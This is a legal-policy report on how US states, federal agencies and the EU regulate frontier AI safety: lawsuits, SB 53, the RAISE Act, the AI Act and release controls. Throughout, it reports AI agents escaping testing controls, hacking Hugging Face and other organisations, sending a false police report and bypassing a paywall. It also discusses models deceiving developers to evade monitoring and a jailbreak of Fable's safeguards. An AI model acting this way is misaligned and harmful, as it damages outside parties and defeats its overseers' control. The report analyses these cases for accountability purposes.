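The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices against companies in every state at once. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' attention. The FTC issued these orders under a power meant for research, so it did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC demanded similar information from social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

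When the FTC brings a case, it has less financial power than its size suggests. It generally can't collect a civil penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive act unless the act broke a specific rule or an existing order. Children's privacy is an exception, because a federal law allows penalties from the first violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court also ended the agency's use of a method it had relied on for decades to win money back for consumers quickly. A state attorney general can threaten OpenAI with penalties over an old advertisement when the FTC often can't.

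The FTC has been more willing to punish false claims about AI than to hold a developer responsible for what customers do with its product. In February 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop making claims it couldn't support. But that December it cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. The agency concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. An FTC that takes this view might still act against a developer that lied about its tests, but it looks less likely to bring a case like California's nuisance claim, so most of the pressure has to come from the states.

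### Who else can sue for the public

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, without waiting for the government to act. They also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, describes the break-in as one of many cases in which developers lost control of their models. For instance, the nonprofits allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

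Private plaintiffs first have to show that they have standing, the right to bring the case. Until 2004, almost anyone could use California's Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf, and Kasky sued Nike without claiming that it had harmed him. Some lawyers exploited this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and demanding money to settle. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people and organisations that have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. The attorney general doesn't have to meet this test.

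A nonprofit can still qualify. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' group sue an insurer because the group had spent staff time helping its members deal with the insurer's policy. Suppose a children's charity moves two employees from their usual work to help schools recover from attacks by AI agents. The charity could base its standing on their wages, but not on the cost of preparing the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter about this kind of spending, which may be one reason the nonprofits chose a state court.

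Even with standing, the nonprofits would be unlikely to win a freeze on new models, because a judge would have to accept that stopping all new models at five companies is a proportionate response to the violations proved against each one. An order to monitor tests or report escapes would be easier to justify. The nonprofits also can't collect civil penalties, which the law reserves for public lawyers. But they can sue when an attorney general won't, and include companies that the state has left out.

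In California, a private party can also sue over a public nuisance if it suffered a special injury that the general public did not share. Hugging Face could probably meet that test, but a person who only worries that agents might attack their bank could not.

### Objections to these suits

Critics can fairly point out that most state attorneys general are elected and that suing a famous company gets attention. The eight October suits came less than three weeks before a general election. Florida's complaint lists lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, alongside the state's own. If a state pays outside lawyers a share of what they win, those lawyers have more reason to seek money than safer products.

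The suits are difficult to describe as one party's project. Bonta is a Democrat, Florida's James Uthmeier is a Republican, and Republicans brought most of the October cases. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general asked Congress not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A politician with selfish reasons can still bring a good case, and the court still has to decide it on the evidence.

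OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out has some support, because two of the examples in the nonprofits' suit involve Anthropic's models and Bonta didn't sue Anthropic. But he has investigated other AI companies. *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces one such investigation, over sexual images of women and children. OpenAI also can't defend against a deception claim by showing that its rivals have similar problems, because the claim depends on whether OpenAI's own promises were true.

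The objection matters more for other companies. California's most damaging figure, the 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI itself. A rival that monitors its agents less closely would have fewer incidents to admit, so companies might conclude that less monitoring is safer for them. A judge can weaken that incentive by imposing lower penalties on companies that find and report their own failures. If the state's account of the subpoenas is right, OpenAI would not deserve much of a reduction.

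Some lawyers also object to "regulation by litigation", in which a government uses a lawsuit to impose rules that its legislature never passed. This objection is weak against deception claims, since the company wrote the promise and the court only has to decide whether it was misleading. It is much stronger against nuisance claims, because a judge deciding whether OpenAI's tests were unreasonably dangerous has to work out how secure a test environment should be, how closely people should watch it and how much delay the extra safety is worth. The judge would do so after the event, for one company, and mostly with evidence from two opposing sides. A legislature can set such a standard in advance and apply it to every developer, but until it does, a nuisance suit may be the only way for the public to challenge a dangerous test.

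## Safety duties under California, New York and EU law

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that sets out in advance what frontier developers must do about safety. A company can break one of these laws by missing a deadline or skipping a required step, so a regulator doesn't have to find an injured customer or a misleading advertisement to enforce it. But none of the three specifies exactly how safe a model must be, and the two American laws largely let each company write its own rules.

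### Who has to do what

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", so she signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, is much closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

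The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this ban. It also drops the outside audits in earlier drafts and lowers the fines, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

One part of the EU's AI Act deals with general-purpose models, and companies have had to follow it since August 2, 2025. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce that part a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused and has to satisfy the AI Office in some other way.

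| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Same threshold | All general-purpose models, with safety duties from about 10^25 calculations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Same threshold | No revenue threshold |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Similar documents | A summary of training data; most safety documents go to the AI Office |
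| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The calculations in the first row are the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 of them would be subject to the EU's safety duties but not to either American law. The amount of computing is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less of it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its thresholds every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

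The revenue test exempts small companies from most of the duties. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a start-up with a very capable model and few customers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a start-up that hid an incident would face no fine under SB 53.

Both state laws address catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A hundred separate suicides would not qualify, even with strong evidence linking them to a chatbot.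 The EU's Code focuses on similar risks but also covers harmful manipulation, which is somewhat closer to the injuries in the chatbot lawsuits.

California's SB 53 could prevent a repeat of Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large developers must now publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they make a new frontier model available to others. The law exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company might try to claim this exemption for a public "preview", but it would struggle to persuade a judge if millions of ordinary people were using the model.

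The law also covers models that a company keeps for itself. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state could learn about models like Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" through these summaries.

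### From a promise to a legal duty

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had misled the public. SB 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The RAISE Act will also require them to follow what they publish, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models from theft. SB 53 requires the company to describe its approach to each subject but doesn't specify what the approach must achieve. A company with low standards can therefore comply by describing them accurately and meeting them.

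Suppose Tern, a developer, promises to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge every 90 days, while its rival Heron promises to test "at appropriate intervals". Tern runs its next test after 93 days and Heron after 300. Tern has broken its framework and could owe a penalty, whereas Heron can argue that it complied. Tern therefore faces more legal risk even though it tested much sooner, and its lawyers will probably advise it to remove the 90-day deadline. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late and faced no legal consequences, but the same lapse today could be a violation.

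Some parts of SB 53 discourage vagueness or limit its harm. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, so a three-day delay should bring only a small penalty. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which lets outsiders see if it has weakened a promise. But the company can make the change before explaining it, and the law doesn't let the attorney general reject a poor explanation.

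The EU's Code is harder to satisfy with general language because it asks companies to define measurable levels of risk, explain why they consider a given level acceptable, and give the AI Office a detailed report on each model. A company that writes precise thresholds for the AI Office would struggle to argue that it can't write them for California. But much of what it gives the AI Office stays confidential, so Californians may never see the more precise version.

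### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required for models at its High cybersecurity threshold. Sam Altman said the coding model, released in February 2026, was the company's first to reach that threshold. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

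OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines strong hacking skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

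Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

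Requiring both abilities could be sensible, because a skilled hacking model that stops after every step for instructions is less likely to go wrong unnoticed than one that works alone for days. But OpenAI published its clarification with the release, when the stricter reading would have delayed the launch or required more work. It could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework beforehand and publishing its reasons.

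SB 53 gives a company a defence against a charge of making a misleading statement if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the rule requiring a company to comply with its framework contains no such defence. If a court adopted the watchdog's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might reduce the penalty, but the text gives the company no clear way to avoid one.

No court had the chance to decide. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project can't sue. The attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release had become public by early December. The office may have investigated and found no violation, or may never have investigated. The difference matters to other companies deciding how strictly to read their own frameworks.

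In its November suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office also alleges that the company fell short of its framework. The office brings its claims under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law rather than SB 53, but it could still use a breach of SB 53 to support the unfair competition claim.

### What counts as an incident

A developer has to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

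- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

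The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger California's AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relays reporting by Politico. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far less than a catastrophe. A lawyer might argue that the law's rule on deception applied because the agents got past OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a security hole is not necessarily deceiving the developer. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

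This is a serious gap in the law. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because the next one may be a crash, and an agent that breaks into a company without hurting anyone is a similar near miss. The RAISE Act's shorter deadline won't close the gap if its definitions exclude the same events. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version aligned some key definitions with California's.

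The EU's Code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit the Code's categories more easily than California's, if the AI Act applies to the tests at all.

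On August 21, days before the legislative session ended, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

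Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, a software executive, who warned that the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself told California's governor in 2025 that start-ups often can't absorb such costs. The worry would be justified if the new duty covered every developer, but it is much weaker if the duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

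A duty to monitor would also need a minimum standard, because a company could otherwise satisfy it with a monitor that a capable model easily evades. METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The public will learn little from the reports that companies do file. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, partly because a detailed account of a security hole could help attackers. The state must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027, but a hospital will probably not be able to tell from it whether its supplier's model has escaped before. The state can pass individual reports to legislators or the federal government.

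### Thirteen minutes of sales

Suppose a developer has sales of $10 billion a quarter, or about $77,000 a minute, and a worldwide annual turnover of $40 billion. The table compares each law's maximum penalty for one violation with those sales.

| Law | Maximum for one violation | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
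| AI Act | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million matters only to smaller companies, because 3% of turnover exceeds it once turnover passes €500 million.

In the earlier example of a rushed release, launching early earned a company an extra $10 million. If the launch broke SB 53 once and the company was certain to pay the full $1 million penalty, it would still come out $9 million ahead. Under the AI Act, even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost the company $12 million on average, enough to make waiting the better choice. This comparison somewhat overstates the EU deterrent, because the Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. A first offence may therefore cost far less than the maximum.

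SB 53, California's AI safety law, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation but doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court could multiply that amount. A company that skipped a promised test for ten models might owe up to $10 million. California could still collect more under its older, general law against deceiving customers, where the maximum is only $2,500 per violation but a judge can count thousands of violations.

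Even a small fine can damage a company, because an official finding that it broke its own safety rules would attract publicity, worry business customers and perhaps help an injured person argue that it was careless. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place. In the EU, breaking a mandatory safety rule can also create a presumption that a product was defective. These indirect effects depend on a regulator bringing a case, however, and no case under SB 53 had become public by early December.

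### The AI Office's first inquiries

The EU's AI Office has stronger investigative powers than SB 53 gives California. It can request documents, demand access to a model and fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. By contrast, California's attorney general went to court after complaining that OpenAI had largely answered his subpoenas with public information.

The Office's first inquiries concern escapes during testing. They cover the Hugging Face break-in and tests in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to reports cited by Irreplaceable Education Fund, an Anthropic model also sent the false report to the Philadelphia police, and Claude got past a paywall to Georgia's vote-count data.

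Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

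In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. Hugging Face is American but has a large office in Paris.

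A formal investigation would be the first real test of the rules for general-purpose models, as Faisal (2026) points out in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. It would not mean that either company had broken the law. The regulator was preparing a case four months after gaining its powers, which is fairly quick for a regulator, but in that time OpenAI had paused and restarted its largest planned training run.

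In January 2026 the Commission opened a case over Grok under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It is investigating whether X, Elon Musk's social network, properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including the risk that users would create and spread sexual images of real people. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for general-purpose models. The Commission can use this law because X is a very large platform in the EU. A developer that sold the same image generator only to other businesses would not face these duties.

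### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The companies' main defence is likely to be that the AI Act doesn't apply to research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research or prototyping before selling them. An experimental model that no customer could buy seems to fit both exclusions, and Constantin reports that lawyers thought the Act didn't cover the tests because of them.

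The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from "the development" of their most powerful models, as well as from their sale and use. If companies could ignore risks during development, that phrase would seem to have little effect. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, long before it goes on sale.

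A company could answer that Article 55's reference to development means flaws that arise during development and later appear in a product, such as a biased training set. On this reading, the reference still has a purpose, but an accident in a laboratory would not itself be a violation.

Another difficulty for OpenAI is that two of its models took part in the break-in. The company has a better defence for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI can't easily claim that it had not reached the market. The company could argue that the version it tested, without the usual safeguards, was a separate research model, but the Commission could reply that removing a product's safeguards doesn't make it a different product.

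The Act's introductory notes partly support each side. They suggest that its duties should not apply when a company uses its own model only internally, provided that the model isn't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights aren't affected. A test that stays on the company's computers would easily qualify for this exemption, but one that ends with agents inside another organisation's database might not, particularly if the database held personal information. The notes guide judges but can't override the Act's articles.

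Both sides have good practical arguments. A company that feared a fine for every unexpected result might test less. But an exemption for all testing would leave the public without the Act's protection when the developer knows least about the model. The companies' reading fits the text better for a purely experimental model, but the Commission's case is stronger for versions of a model already on sale. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's courts will probably have to settle the question.

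Even if the EU loses that argument, research that falls outside the AI Act must still comply with other EU law, and member states have their own laws against computer intrusion. The intrusion laws usually require intent, which is hard to prove when a company didn't know that its agents had escaped.

### Whether federal law will replace state law

In the US, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law replacing the state laws.

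Without waiting for Congress, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order aimed to avoid "50 discordant" sets of rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge it.

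An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court to block it. It could argue that state rules for frontier models place too heavy a burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pig farming that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Congress has a much clearer power to override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

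Companies have reasonable grounds for wanting one national law. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and federal officials have intelligence about weapons and hacking that state officials lack. But the burden of different state laws is easy to exaggerate while those laws resemble each other. A developer facing California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour one can meet both by reporting everything within 72 hours.

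OpenAI has built a strategy on this similarity. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's global affairs chief, describes "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible safeguards that later become a national standard. Illinois has also advanced a frontier safety bill. By September, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national requirements based on a model's capabilities and promising to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

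Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was less impressed by the industry's new support for regulation. He pointed out that some of the companies now asking for it had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Their change of mind may be sincere, since the escapes in the summer of 2026 gave them new evidence, but a company that supports regulation in general can still work to weaken a particular bill.

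In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The draft disappointed many safety advocates, who considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Outside evaluators would not need a licence to check models, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

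A national law could set a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they can't. A ceiling could be an improvement if the federal rules were strong and a federal agency enforced them. A ceiling with weak rules would remove the states' protections and prevent states from responding to the next escape. Congress could also take years to update the law, whereas California's legislature can amend SB 53 in any annual session.

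The wording could also affect whether injured people can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring different state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked a patient's injury suit over a federally approved catheter. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug with a federally approved label, because Congress had passed no similar clause for prescription drugs. A broadly worded federal AI law could therefore block suits like the Raines', even if its sponsors only meant to replace SB 53, unless Congress expressly preserved such suits.

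## Government power to delay or stop a release

Courts and regulators usually step in after a company has broken a rule or hurt someone. A government that controls releases can require the developer to satisfy an official before customers get the model, even if nobody has been harmed. The EU's AI Act includes a power to restrict or withdraw a model, but in 2026 it was the US government that used such a power on frontier models.

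The power to delay or stop a release can prevent even a catastrophe too large for any developer to pay for. But officials have to judge the danger before it appears. They also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will probably blame them if they approve a model that later causes a disaster, but will rarely notice if they delay a safe one.

### The June order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the release to those partners, so the public could wait longer than 30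 days.

A May draft had allowed 90 days. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The final order rules out such a system. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

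The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A chatbot that encourages teenagers to hide suicidal thoughts would not be covered unless it was also very good at hacking.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defence against hackers. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either version.

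The department used export control law, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Under this law, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the US can also count as an export. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a later lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal charges.

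Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers with access to Amazon's report could check it. The government published no evidence of its own, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that officials had described their evidence only verbally. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce under-secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

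Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

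### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model before it launched. The government had never made such a request of an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this arrangement the "long-term default" because it kept the model from people who needed it, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9.

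The government published no account of what it learned in those 13 days. Limiting who could buy the model did not make OpenAI's own tests safer, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in that month.

### Who tests, and how a company can object

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the government's testing. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Before launch, the company had also worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute to test the safeguards by attacking them. Despite weeks of cooperation with government testers, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable three days after releasing it.

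No public standard sets out how good a model's safeguards must be. The NSA's secret threshold only determines which models are powerful enough to review. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak, meaning a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
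- How easily could someone else find it?

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first question. A scale like this would help officials explain why one jailbreak justifies a withdrawal and another doesn't. But Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would all benefit from low scores for their own models.

A company that disagrees with the government has few options. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Under export control rules, a company can apply for a licence or appeal to a Commerce under-secretary. But Lutnick, who outranks the under-secretaries, signed the letter to Anthropic himself. The 2018 export control law also exempts the department's decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still argue that the order was unconstitutional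 or went beyond what the law allows.

One constitutional argument would rely on free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. These could resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court held that a state film licensing board had to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and prove that the ban was justified. Even a company with a good legal argument loses sales while its model is offline, so it will usually prefer to negotiate.

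### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the government now licenses AI models in practice, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 was hardly voluntary, coming two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. The center is left-leaning, but a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

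The other side can point to the order's text. Just Security, a legal journal, published an argument that the president could not have created a mandatory system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. That may be correct about the order, but the Commerce Department had a statute when it acted against Anthropic, and for 18 days it required the company to have an actual licence.

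OpenAI's case is less clear because no law stopped it from refusing the government's requests. But those requests continued after GPT-5.6. A list of records that the government later had to compile includes 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that name the partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. This is good evidence that in September officials were still approving who could use new models, but it doesn't show that they would have punished a company for going ahead without approval.

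### Rules the public can't read

The government finished its framework by August 1 and showed it only to selected companies. The framework is unclassified, but an official told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen groups, including the progressive Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, also asked the White House to publish it.

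In a letter dated October 30, which became public in early November, the government refused to release information on its AI testing framework, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. One reason it gave was that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption applies only to properly classified records, so the government will have to explain how it covers a document that an official had described as unclassified. The withheld records include a draft executive order, the only record the government identified on its legal authority for the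 framework.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the hacking tests could help a developer train a model to pass them, and the lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. But attackers probably wouldn't benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can appeal.

In Bovens's terms, the government has become a forum that can question a developer and impose consequences, but almost nobody can question the government about how it uses this power. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A hospital waiting for a new model can't tell whether officials found a danger or haven't finished reviewing it.

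### Approval in China and for medicines

Since 2023, China has required approval for generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. The provider assesses its own service and files the results with the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The provincial office then passes them to the national office. The filing includes the provider's rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

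A 2024 technical standard sets numerical targets. The provider draws at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. These targets are clear, but they measure how often a model fails, not how badly. A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, even if one of them explained how to make a biological weapon.

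The standard also covers political content, such as material that undermines state power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the process as a licensing regime that gives the Chinese government a veto over what AI products may output. It warns that American officials could use their power over releases in the same way.

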